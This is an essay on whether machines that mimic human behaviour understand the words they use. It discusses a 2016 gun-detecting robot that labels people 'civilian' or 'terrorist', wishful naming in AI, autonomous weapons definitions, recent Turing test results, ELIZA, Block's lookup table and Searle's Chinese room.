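# Machines that act like humans without understanding the terms they use

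## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long argued over whether a machine that performs a task like a human also understands the words people use for that task. The argument matters in war because engineers build software that classifies people with words such as "civilian", and the law of war forbids soldiers to attack anyone to whom that word applies.

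*HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (Sawarkar, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2016) describes one such system. A six-wheeled robot carries a camera and streams video to a server. Software on the server finds a person in the frame, cuts out that part of the picture and passes it to a neural network. The operator wears virtual-reality goggles and sees the video overlaid with a green box around anyone the network has classed as a civilian, a red box around anyone it has classed as a "probable terrorist", and a number that the engineers describe as the percent probability that the person is a terrorist.

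The network detects guns. The engineers write that the features of a terrorist might include weapons, facial emotions or walking patterns, but that their project uses only the weapon. An armed soldier on the operator's own side therefore gets a red box, and the engineers leave distinguishing armed servicemen from armed strangers to future work. The same rule would put a red box around a farmer with a shotgun and a green box around a bomb-maker with empty hands.

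The gun is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the property that matters (here, being a terrorist). How much gets lost in the swap shows up in the number on the box. A network trained on pictures with and without firearms can at best estimate the probability that a picture contains a firearm. If the gun is the only evidence the picture gives, the probability that the person is a terrorist is

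P(terrorist | picture) = P(terrorist | gun) × P(gun | picture) + P(terrorist | no gun) × P(no gun | picture)

This equals P(gun | picture) for every picture only if everyone with a gun is a terrorist and nobody without one is. Suppose instead that one armed person in ten is a terrorist and no unarmed person is. When the network is 90% sure of a gun, the operator should see 9% for "terrorist" but sees 90%.

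### How a recogniser gets its labels

A program that assigns a label to an image or a record is a recogniser; one that marks each shape in a street scene "person" or "vehicle" is a simple case. (Even this name is a little generous. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* puts "recognize" beside "think" and "understand" among the verbs that describe software as if it had a mind. The word claims nothing more than that labels come out.)

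To train a recogniser, people first collect pictures and label each one. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in pixel values and produces a score for each label. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into fractions that add up to one. If the scores are z₁ to zₙ, label k gets exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of all the exp(z) terms. The training program then takes p, the fraction that went to the correct label, and computes a penalty, usually −log p. The penalty rises as p falls, from 0.11 when p is 0.9 to 2.3 when p is 0.1. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats the process with more pictures, many thousands of times. Afterwards, the engineers run the network on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. The share it gets wrong is the error rate.

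Sawarkar and colleagues had too little data and hardware to do all this from scratch. They took a 22-layer network that a team at Google had trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, including revolvers and hammers. They replaced its last layer with a new one that had eight outputs, then retrained the network on pictures of rifles, pistols and revolvers and on arbitrary pictures without weapons. The retrained network had an error rate of 40% on very noisy video.

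That is a poor score, and a modern network would surely do better. The main difficulty is that even a network that made no errors on such a test would only be a perfect detector of firearms. The engineers call their collection a "terrorist dataset", but by their own description its positive examples are images of firearms, so the training could not have taught the network to tell a terrorist from anyone else who is armed.

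The word "civilian" plays no part in the arithmetic either, because the network represents each label as a position in a list. Replacing the word with "customer" or "blue" would leave the training and the resulting weights unchanged. The software displays the word when it draws the green box, and the person wearing the goggles reads it with all the meaning "civilian" has for people.

A human guard ordered to mark anyone with a gun would mark much the same people as a good version of this network, if the video were clear. This is behavioural resemblance, which means that a machine's outputs match what a human would do or say on the same task. The match may hold only within a narrow domain, the limited range of tasks and conditions in which people built, trained and tested the system. The domain of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was chess. Recognisers can also fail outside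 their domain because they rely on shortcuts, features that happened to work in the training pictures. The guard could also explain why a policeman with a rifle is not a terrorist, and she would hesitate over a hostage who had been forced to hold a gun. Understanding a term is the grasp that lets someone apply it correctly in new cases like these, explain it, and see what follows from it, though accounts differ on what that grasp is.

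### Wishful mnemonics

In programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for. The name does not affect how the program runs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticized his colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called such names wishful mnemonics because they express the ability that the author hopes for. He argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

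If the robot's label "probable terrorist" were renamed G0034, the training pictures would convince a newcomer that G0034 picks out firearms rather than terrorists. The system contains nothing else she could examine.

A program can also pass McDermott's test. If people who know it only as G0034 still conclude that it understands something, its original name was fair. His charge stands only "until proven innocent", so a grand name is no evidence that the program lacks the ability.

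Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that these words mislead the public and the press and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even if engineers use them as shorthand and know what their programs do. She also finds wishful mnemonics in the names of tests. When programs outscored people on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", journalists took the name literally and wrote headlines saying that a machine had beaten humans at understanding language, although the test covered only a very limited version of that ability.

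The programs that take such tests today are mostly language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and usually trained further to follow instructions. Given the words "A civilian is a person who", a language model continues with likely words and may well produce a correct definition. Some models write intermediate text before they answer. Developers call this text a "chain of thought" and the models "reasoning models". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) asks whether these terms are also wishful mnemonics.

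Nobody in that dispute denies that the models work; one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The dispute is about the role of the text a model writes before its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and he attributed an earlier critical result from Apple to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

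The experiments seem to undermine the name "chain of thought", at least for the models tested, because a text that can be replaced with dots isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. They give much less reason to reject the word "reasoning", since whatever the network computes on its way to a correct proof might still deserve that name. The researchers the magazine interviewed also granted that results from smaller, open models may not apply to the newest ones.

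The names given to parts of a weapon may mislead legislators and commanders. Sharkey and Suchman (2013), in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, applied McDermott's warning to the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argued that robots could in some circumstances be more humane on the battlefield than soldiers. Arkin's design includes a variable for guilt, a single number that goes up each time the system registers an ethical violation, which it does on human input. Once the number passes a fixed maximum, the machine stops firing, much as a thermostat turns off the heating. Sharkey and Suchman point out that "weapons disabler" would describe the variable just as well without the connotations of "guilt". They worry about what lawmakers will permit if they come to believe that a robot can feel guilt and compassion.

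They criticize the variable's name. A weapon that stops firing after a certain number of recorded violations may well be safer than one that keeps firing, but renaming the variable would not change how safe it is.

### Understanding and consciousness

Saying that someone feels guilt implies both that she feels something and that she understands what she did, why it was wrong, and what else would be wrong for the same reason. The feeling requires consciousness, which means having experiences of any kind. Consciousness can exist without understanding of a given term, since a newborn baby presumably feels pain but has no idea what a civilian is. Whether understanding can exist without consciousness is disputed.

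The way software talks can encourage both beliefs. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) classifies wording that implies thinking, remembering or understanding as an expression of intelligence, which it associates with cognition. It links expressions of vulnerability with sentience, and adds that a single piece of text often combines several kinds of expression. A chatbot that apologises for misunderstanding a question implies that it normally understands and that it is sorry.

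For the word "civilian", the question is whether a system understands it. One can test whether the system applies the word correctly to a farmer with a shotgun, explains its answer and draws the right consequences, without first settling whether it feels anything. Arkin's variable also fails to give a system understanding. It contains no information about what makes an act a violation, because people tell the system when one has occurred.

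### Who selects the target

The robot of 2016 is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes, ranks or describes targets and leaves the decision to people. Sawarkar and colleagues call it "assistive" and write that the final decision lies with the human handler. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the wording that the United Nations rapporteur Christof Heyns used in 2013. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, adopted his wording, and the Red Cross definition of 2016 is very close to it.

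Autonomy in this sense concerns who picks the target, so a weapon can have it with hardly any grasp of what the target is. The Israeli Harpy, which Sharkey and Suchman describe, is a munition that loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal. It looks the signal up in a database and attacks the radar if the signal isn't listed as friendly. It doesn't check whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a hospital.

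Some governments have defined the term differently. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares twelve official definitions. The British one of 2018 describes an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and the Canadian one of the same year also mentions the system's understanding of the world and of itself. This is McDermott's problem in official policy. If only a machine that understands counts as autonomous, a government can promise not to build autonomous weapons and still build the Harpy. Article 36, a campaign group, made a similar complaint about Britain's statement that it had no plans to develop such weapons. Israel, by contrast, told other states in 2018 that no one should regard these weapons as "deciding" anything, since humans always decide. That avoids the wishful verb,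 but it also ignores the fact that the person who launches a Harpy doesn't choose which radar it will hit.

The principle of distinction in the law of war applies whether a person or a machine selects the target. It allows fighting forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. To follow it, forces must tell combatants from civilians, whom the law defines mainly as people who are not combatants. They must also spare enemies who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through wounds, capture or surrender.

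A label on a screen can therefore help decide whether someone is killed, even when the network behind it has only ever sorted pictures of guns. This raises two questions. If a machine acts like a person on some task, what does that prove about whether it understands the task's terms? And when it misapplies the term "civilian", what are the consequences for the people it labels and for those who rely on the label?

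## Whether human-like behaviour proves understanding

People usually find out whether someone understands a word by talking with her. Using the same method on a machine gives a short argument:

1. Anything that converses the way a person does understands the words it uses.
2. This machine converses the way a person does.
3. Therefore this machine understands the words it uses.

If anything that behaves like a human understands the words it uses, and some machine behaves like a human, then that machine understands the words it uses. For decades no machine came close to behaving like a human, so philosophers argued against the first premise by imagining machines that did so without understanding. Real machines can now behave like humans, at least in short conversations.

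The first premise can be a strict law or a rule of thumb. If it is a strict law, a single mindless machine that talks like a person would refute it, even if the machine were imaginary. A few such machines would not refute a rule of thumb, which means only that something that talks like a person is likely to understand.

### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a parlour game. He objected that if common usage determined the meaning of "think", a Gallup poll could answer the original question, which he found absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions both and reads their typewritten answers. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether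 the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version people now call the Turing test, the interrogator talks with one person and one machine and has to say which is the person.

The conversation is typed, so the machine's body does not affect the result, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet (the witness declines), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not mention the error there, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes because its accuracy would otherwise reveal it.

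Turing admitted that the imitation game might be too hard on machines. A machine might do something that should be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it loses. He called this a very strong objection, but said it needn't worry anyone if some machine plays well anyway. So he treated winning as good grounds for crediting a machine with thought, and drew no conclusion from losing. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant his paper on the game more as "propaganda" than as a penetrating contribution to philosophy.

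Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, declared in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and likewise the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. He wrote that people avoid this conclusion by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

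Turing pointed out that examiners already use conversation to discover whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined such an examination for a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering this well as an "easy contrivance", a phrase he took to cover things like a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

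The examination is a much better reply than the polite convention. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a witness with a stock of memorised lines soon runs out, and the questions test how well the witness understands particular words. The polite convention is based on more than politeness when it is applied to people, because someone who assumes that her neighbour thinks also knows that he has the same kind of brain as she has and learned to speak in much the same way. With a machine, the conversation is her only evidence.

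### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, so the machine would win at least 30% of its games. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; results first circulated in 2025) sets a stricter standard of 50%, at which interrogators do no better than chance.

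The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes before choosing which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

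The models received one of two sets of instructions. The short set told the model to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human, and included some recent news and details of the game. The longer set also gave it the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, was included to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the human.

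| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific workers, who had to keep talking for a full fifteen minutes. The median conversation was 22 messages long. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the same persona to its successor, GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Interrogators did no better than chance at telling GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1 from a person.

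The second premise therefore holds for casual chats of up to 15 minutes, which is more than most sceptics expected. But if GPT-4.5 had been indistinguishable from a person, interrogators would have judged it to be the human about half the time, not 73%. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so something did separate the machine from the people, and the interrogators misread it. Jones and Bergen explain that an interrogator compares each witness with her own idea of how humans and machines talk, and that a machine can fit her idea of a human better than a real human does. They add that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

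Interrogators mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). They tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. They most often justified their verdicts by citing style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation ran. Those who judged a witness human because it lacked some piece of knowledge tended to be right. Benjamin Bergen explained in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, much as Turing's witness did when it got its sum wrong.

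A win is weak evidence that a machine understands the words it uses. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without changing the network's weights, and a paragraph about slang and introversion can hardly have doubled the model's understanding. GPT-4o won slightly less often than ELIZA, a far less capable program. The win rate depends on how human a witness sounds, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

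They argue that superficial tricks alone can't make a machine win, because it has to beat a real person each time, though superficial faults can make it lose. This is partly right. A model that could not follow the conversation would presumably lose to most people, whatever slang it used. But once both witnesses can follow small talk, style may well decide which one wins, and small talk rarely requires the kind of answer that Turing's examiner demanded about a winter's day.

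### ELIZA and its users

In *ELIZA*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) explained his program in plain terms to spoil its effect. He wrote that a program's "magic crumbles away" once someone explains how it works, and that few programs needed this more than his. He built it at MIT between 1964 and 1966, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first program designed explicitly for interaction with humans.

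ELIZA searches each typed sentence for keywords. Each keyword has patterns for cutting the sentence into pieces and templates for building a reply from them. For example, if the user types "It seems that you hate me", one pattern for "you" matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", so it cuts the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template discards the first piece and puts the third into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program would handle any other verb in place of "hate" the same way. Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner who understands only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and, wishing to seem interested, asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

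Keywords also have ranks. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", because people who say "everybody" often have someone particular in mind, and ELIZA can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" If the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with their boyfriend making them come there. This is the most perceptive line in the conversation, and the program produced it because it found no keyword in what the user had typed. The largest dictionary anyone had tried at the time held about 50 keywords.

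ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, which largely explains why the program seemed to understand its users. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users likewise supplied the understanding that the program lacked. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) recounts in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

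Weizenbaum concluded that a program can very easily create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgement that deserves trust. He thought this dangerous. Ten years later, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that even brief exposure to a simple program could produce delusional thinking in quite normal people. But he had also argued, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose, and that neither people nor machines ever achieve absolute understanding.

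ELIZA is a counterexample to a sloppy version of the first premise, that anything people believe understands them does understand them. It isn't a counterexample to the strict version, because it doesn't converse like a person for long once someone sets out to test it. Interrogators in the recent tests still judged it human 23% of the time, but this was partly because expectations of AI have changed. Many who chose it told Jones and Bergen that it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

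### Block's lookup table

The trouble with ELIZA's users suggests removing the human judge from the test, as Block did. He thought judges could fall for mindless programs and could also reject intelligent machines that sound mechanical. So he granted his opponents a definition that doesn't involve a judge, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He then described a machine that fits this definition but has no intelligence.

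A very large team of programmers writes down every possible one-hour conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and stores them in a machine. The programmers might base the replies on one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, to keep them consistent. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with that remark, picks one and prints its next line. When the person answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is over. Like the sonnet recording that Turing dismissed, the machine only plays back stored words, though it has an enormous number of switches for selecting them.

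Block's machine always replies sensibly because a programmer chose each reply in advance. Block said it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, since all the intelligence it shows is the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. The philosopher Michael Dummett had held the opposite view. He wrote that if a robot behaves in just the ways that are essential to a speaker of a language, people have as much right to say it knows the language as they have with a human speaker, however different its mechanism.

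Block agreed with Dummett up to a point. Suppose Martians trade with people, write for human journals and make films people enjoy, and psychologists then discover that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms. Block thought it would be chauvinism to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent. He thought many kinds of processing can produce intelligent behaviour, but looking up a prepared answer isn't one of them.

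In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine has no intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour already shows this, without any appeal to its inner processes. He compares the machine to a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else is whispering to him. The comparison is apt, but a listener who hears only the poetry cannot tell that anyone is whispering. She would have to find out how the suitor produces his words, which seems to concede most of Block's point that inner processes matter.

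The size of the table raises a different problem. Take a conversation of only 100 words, roughly what eight short messages come to, and a vocabulary of 20,000. There are 20,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of sequences is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = (2 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰

The machine needs only one good reply to each remark, but the definition requires a sensible reply to whatever the other party types. The table must therefore cover gibberish, which makes up most of the possible word sequences. (Jones and Bergen's interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters.) If the other party contributes 50 of the 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000, the table has to cover 20,000⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 10²¹⁵. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever build such a table, even for a five-minute chat.

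Block replied that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and that such a claim has to hold for every conceivable machine, however impractical. If they added that the replies must come from something smaller than a gigantic table, they would be accepting his position that the way a machine produces its replies matters.

This seems right, and it defeats the first premise as a strict law. It weakens the rule of thumb much less, because a table too large to fit into the universe can't explain the behaviour of a machine in a data centre. Similarly, someone who receives a long and thoughtful letter doesn't worry that a monkey produced it by hitting keys at random, though a monkey conceivably could.

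Current language models are not such tables either. LLaMa-3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion weights. A table with one entry per weight could cover every two-word opening from a vocabulary of 20,000 words, but only about 5% of three-word openings. Yet the model gives relevant replies to long messages that nobody has written before, so it must be computing them from something more general than a list of conversations. It may still have memorised a good deal, and some of its general methods may be shallow.

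A program's small size is weak evidence of understanding by itself. ELIZA needed only 50 keywords because its replies were vague enough to suit almost any remark. A small program that gives specific, correct answers to a wide range of new questions is harder to dismiss, because it can't rely on a giant table or vague replies. Finding out how it produces those answers partly involves looking inside the network.

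### The Chinese room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, thought that looking inside a machine would never help show that it understands, at least if all we found there was a program. He opposed what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things. Researchers at Yale under Roger Schank had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program can answer that he did not, although the story doesn't include that detail. Some people took this as proof that the program understood the story.

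Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in, identifying them only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming batches a story and questions, and call what he passes out answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle said he would still understand no Chinese. He would be doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so the computer wouldn't understand Chinese by running it either.

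In later writings he reduced the argument to three premises:

- Programs are formal. Their rules pick out symbols by shape and take no account of what the symbols mean.
- Minds have content. A thought about a hamburger is about something.
- Form alone does not suffice for content.

These premises imply that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The room is meant to support the last premise, on which the argument depends almost entirely. The room is also a counterexample to the claim that anything that converses like a person understands. Unlike Block's machine, it covers every possible program, including ones that learn and reason.

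Searle collected replies while presenting the paper at various universities. One, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rule book and the papers, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. People who give this reply say Searle looked for understanding in the wrong place, so the room doesn't support the premise about form and content. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The man would then contain the entire system, Searle argued, and still have no idea what the symbols mean.

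That answer assumes that if the man contains the system, he must be aware of whatever it understands, and it's not obvious why he should be. People are unaware of many processes in their own heads, and a man who had memorised such a program might have a second source of answers in his head that knows what a hamburger is, even though he doesn't know the Chinese word for one. Searle found the idea absurd, and many readers agree, probably partly because they picture a man with a manageable book. Someone who did the arithmetic of LLaMa-3.1-405B by hand, with one multiplication per second for each weight, would need about 13,000 years to produce a single word. It's hard to have reliable intuitions about what such a process could amount to. Searle would say that adding more symbol shuffling doesn't produce understanding, but the systems reply disputes exactly that claim.

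Defenders of the robot reply accept that a program that only exchanges text doesn't understand it, because form alone isn't enough for content. They argue that a computer inside a robot with a camera and arms would understand, because its symbols would have causal connections to actual hamburgers. Philosophers call this connection grounding, and it is supposed to supply what form lacks. Searle welcomed the concession, because strong AI had claimed that the program was enough. He also denied that the robot would understand. Some of the symbols that reach the man in the room could come from the robot's camera, and some of those he passes out could move its arms, and he would know nothing about either. But Searle is again looking for understanding in the man, so his argument won't persuade anyone who accepts the systems reply.

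In the brain-simulator reply, the program imitates, neuron by neuron, what happens in a native Chinese speaker's brain while she answers the questions. According to this reply, if she understands Chinese, the program must too. This contradicts Searle's premise that form is not sufficient for content, because it treats the form of a brain's activity as sufficient for understanding. Searle responded by describing a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, in which each connection matches a synapse in the speaker's brain. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet, on his view, the simulation reproduces the pattern of neuron firings without the brain's power to produce understanding.

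Searle's comparison with a simulated storm doesn't fit some things that computers do, since a simulated calculation of 2 + 2 does yield 4, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like the storm or the calculation. Searle allowed that an artificial machine could understand if it had the physical powers by which the brain produces understanding, but he never said what those powers are or how anyone would test a machine for them.

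The other-minds reply restates Turing's polite convention. It holds that we know other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so anyone who credits them with understanding must also credit a computer that behaves the same way. This defends the inference from behaviour to understanding without disputing any of Searle's three premises. Searle answered that he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they have minds, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that this can't be just running a program and producing the right output, because the man in the room does that without understanding.

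Searle's answer separates what understanding is from how people detect it. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. Elsewhere in the paper, Searle explained that people ascribe mental states to apes and dogs because they can't otherwise make sense of the animals' behaviour, and because they can see that the animals are made of similar stuff to themselves. So he too treated behaviour as evidence, along with how the creature is made.

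### What behaviour is evidence of

If behaviour is evidence, its weight depends on how easily something without understanding could have produced it. Probability theory has a formula for this, in which the odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(behaviour | understanding) / P(behaviour | no understanding)

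Suppose that a witness who understands the word "civilian" has a 90% chance of getting through a friendly chat about the news, and a witness who doesn't has an 80% chance. A successful chat then multiplies the odds that the witness understands the word by only 90/80, or about 1.1. Now suppose that the examiner asks about an unfamiliar case, and that the chance of a good answer is 90% for a witness who understands the word and 10% for one who doesn't. A good answer multiplies the odds by nine. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fifteen minutes of small talk can be weaker evidence of understanding than one good question of the kind Turing put to his sonnet writer.

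More questions help only if they rule out different explanations. If each good answer multiplies the odds that the witness understands by 9, three would multiply them by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, provided that a witness without understanding had to be lucky each time. If one hidden cause could produce all three answers, such as a text that contained the same cases, the second and third would add very little.

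The likely explanations other than understanding also differ between a student, a language model and ELIZA. A student who defines "civilian" well could have learnt the definition by heart, but she can't have memorised a whole library. A language model has trained on an enormous amount of text by people who did understand the word, so the same definition is weaker evidence that it understands, and a sensible answer about a case unlike anything in that text matters more. For ELIZA, the alternative explanation is a list of templates that anyone can read.

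The 2016 robot put a green box around anyone without a gun. The alternative explanation is that it only detected guns, and a gun detector would put the boxes in the same places whether or not anything in the system understood the word "civilian". The ratio in the formula is therefore one, and no number of correct boxes would change the odds that the robot understood the word.

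## What it is to understand a term

What would the robot have needed in order to understand "civilian"? Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, and a simpler word makes the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose that a scanner, a student and a parent all deal with the word "poison":

- The scanner photographs bottles in a warehouse and beeps when it finds a skull and crossbones on a label.
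- The student has memorised a definition: a poison is a substance that causes illness or death when a living thing takes in even a small amount.
- The parent has just moved house and finds an unlabelled bottle under the kitchen sink. She doesn't taste it or mix it with anything. She puts it where her toddler can't reach it and phones the previous owner.

Most people would say that the parent understands "poison" and the scanner doesn't, and want to ask the student a few more questions.

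Philosophers have written more about understanding why something happens, or understanding a whole subject, than about understanding a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys this work and mostly leaves words and languages aside. Ideas from this work apply fairly well to the word "poison", because someone with no idea what poisons do has hardly grasped the word, but they would apply less well to "hello".

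### Recognising, defining and getting it right

If every poison in the warehouse carries a skull and nothing else does, the scanner never makes a mistake there. Its accuracy depends on the people who label the bottles, because the skull is only a proxy for poison. The scanner would still beep if someone refilled a marked bottle with water, and it would stay silent over weedkiller in a lemonade bottle. The parent might well make more errors. If she mistook vinegar for poison, she would be wrong about the bottle but not about what "poison" means, and she would know whom to ask.

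People can also recognise things without understanding them. Chicken-sexers, who sort chicks into males and females, are the usual example, because they supposedly can't say what they go by. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it seems fine to say that such a person knows a chick's sex, but odd to say that someone understands the American Civil War and can't explain anything about it. (Stephen Grimm, one of the philosophers in this debate, thinks understanding can be inarticulate too. The parent might define poison as "stuff that kills you" and still be the right person to leave in charge of the bottle.)

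The student's definition is better than hers, but he may have only memorized it. One could ask him whether chocolate is a poison. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, and his definition mentions "a living thing", so he could work out the answer. He has started to understand the word if he does this, but not if he can only repeat the definition. His confidence doesn't show that he understands it, because people often feel they understand how a helicopter stays up, or how pedals drive a bicycle, until someone asks them to explain.

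### Four accounts of the grasp

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) sorts the main accounts of understanding by whether they center on abilities, causes, connections, or compression into a rule.

Alison Hills defends the first. She calls the relevant abilities cognitive control. In her example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone accepts on a friend's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but may have only a dim idea of how the two claims are related. To understand, that person must be able to use the relation, such as by drawing further conclusions from it. By this standard, the parent passes because she can apply "poison" to a bottle that nobody has described to her, and the student passes if he can handle the chocolate case. The scanner fails because it can do only one thing.

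Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that abilities don't distinguish understanding from ordinary knowledge, which also requires them. A driver knows that the light is red only if she would have noticed had it been green. The scanner has something like this ability, because it stops beeping if someone peels off the skull. Hills therefore needs to say which abilities count and why they belong together.

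Grimm answers that they come from grasping how things depend on one another. He pictures this grasp as a map whose points are things that can vary and whose arrows show what changes as a result. Someone who understands can imagine changing one point and follow the arrows. On a map for "poison", arrows run to harm from the contents of a bottle and the amount drunk. Another arrow runs from the contents to the label, because someone labelled the bottle according to what was in it, but no arrow runs from the label to the harm.

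Suppose that one bottle in ten holds poison, that exactly those bottles carry a skull, and that poison harms everyone who drinks it. For someone who drinks from a bottle,

P(harm | the bottle has a skull) = 1

P(harm | someone has painted a skull on a bottle picked at random) = 0.1

Statisticians write the second probability as P(harm | do(skull)), where "do" means that someone has intervened. The scanner uses only the first. The parent understands the second without arithmetic because she knows that drawing a skull on the milk carton wouldn't make the milk dangerous. The student's definition gives him one causal link, from taking in a poison to falling ill, and leaves out what half the dose or an antidote would do.

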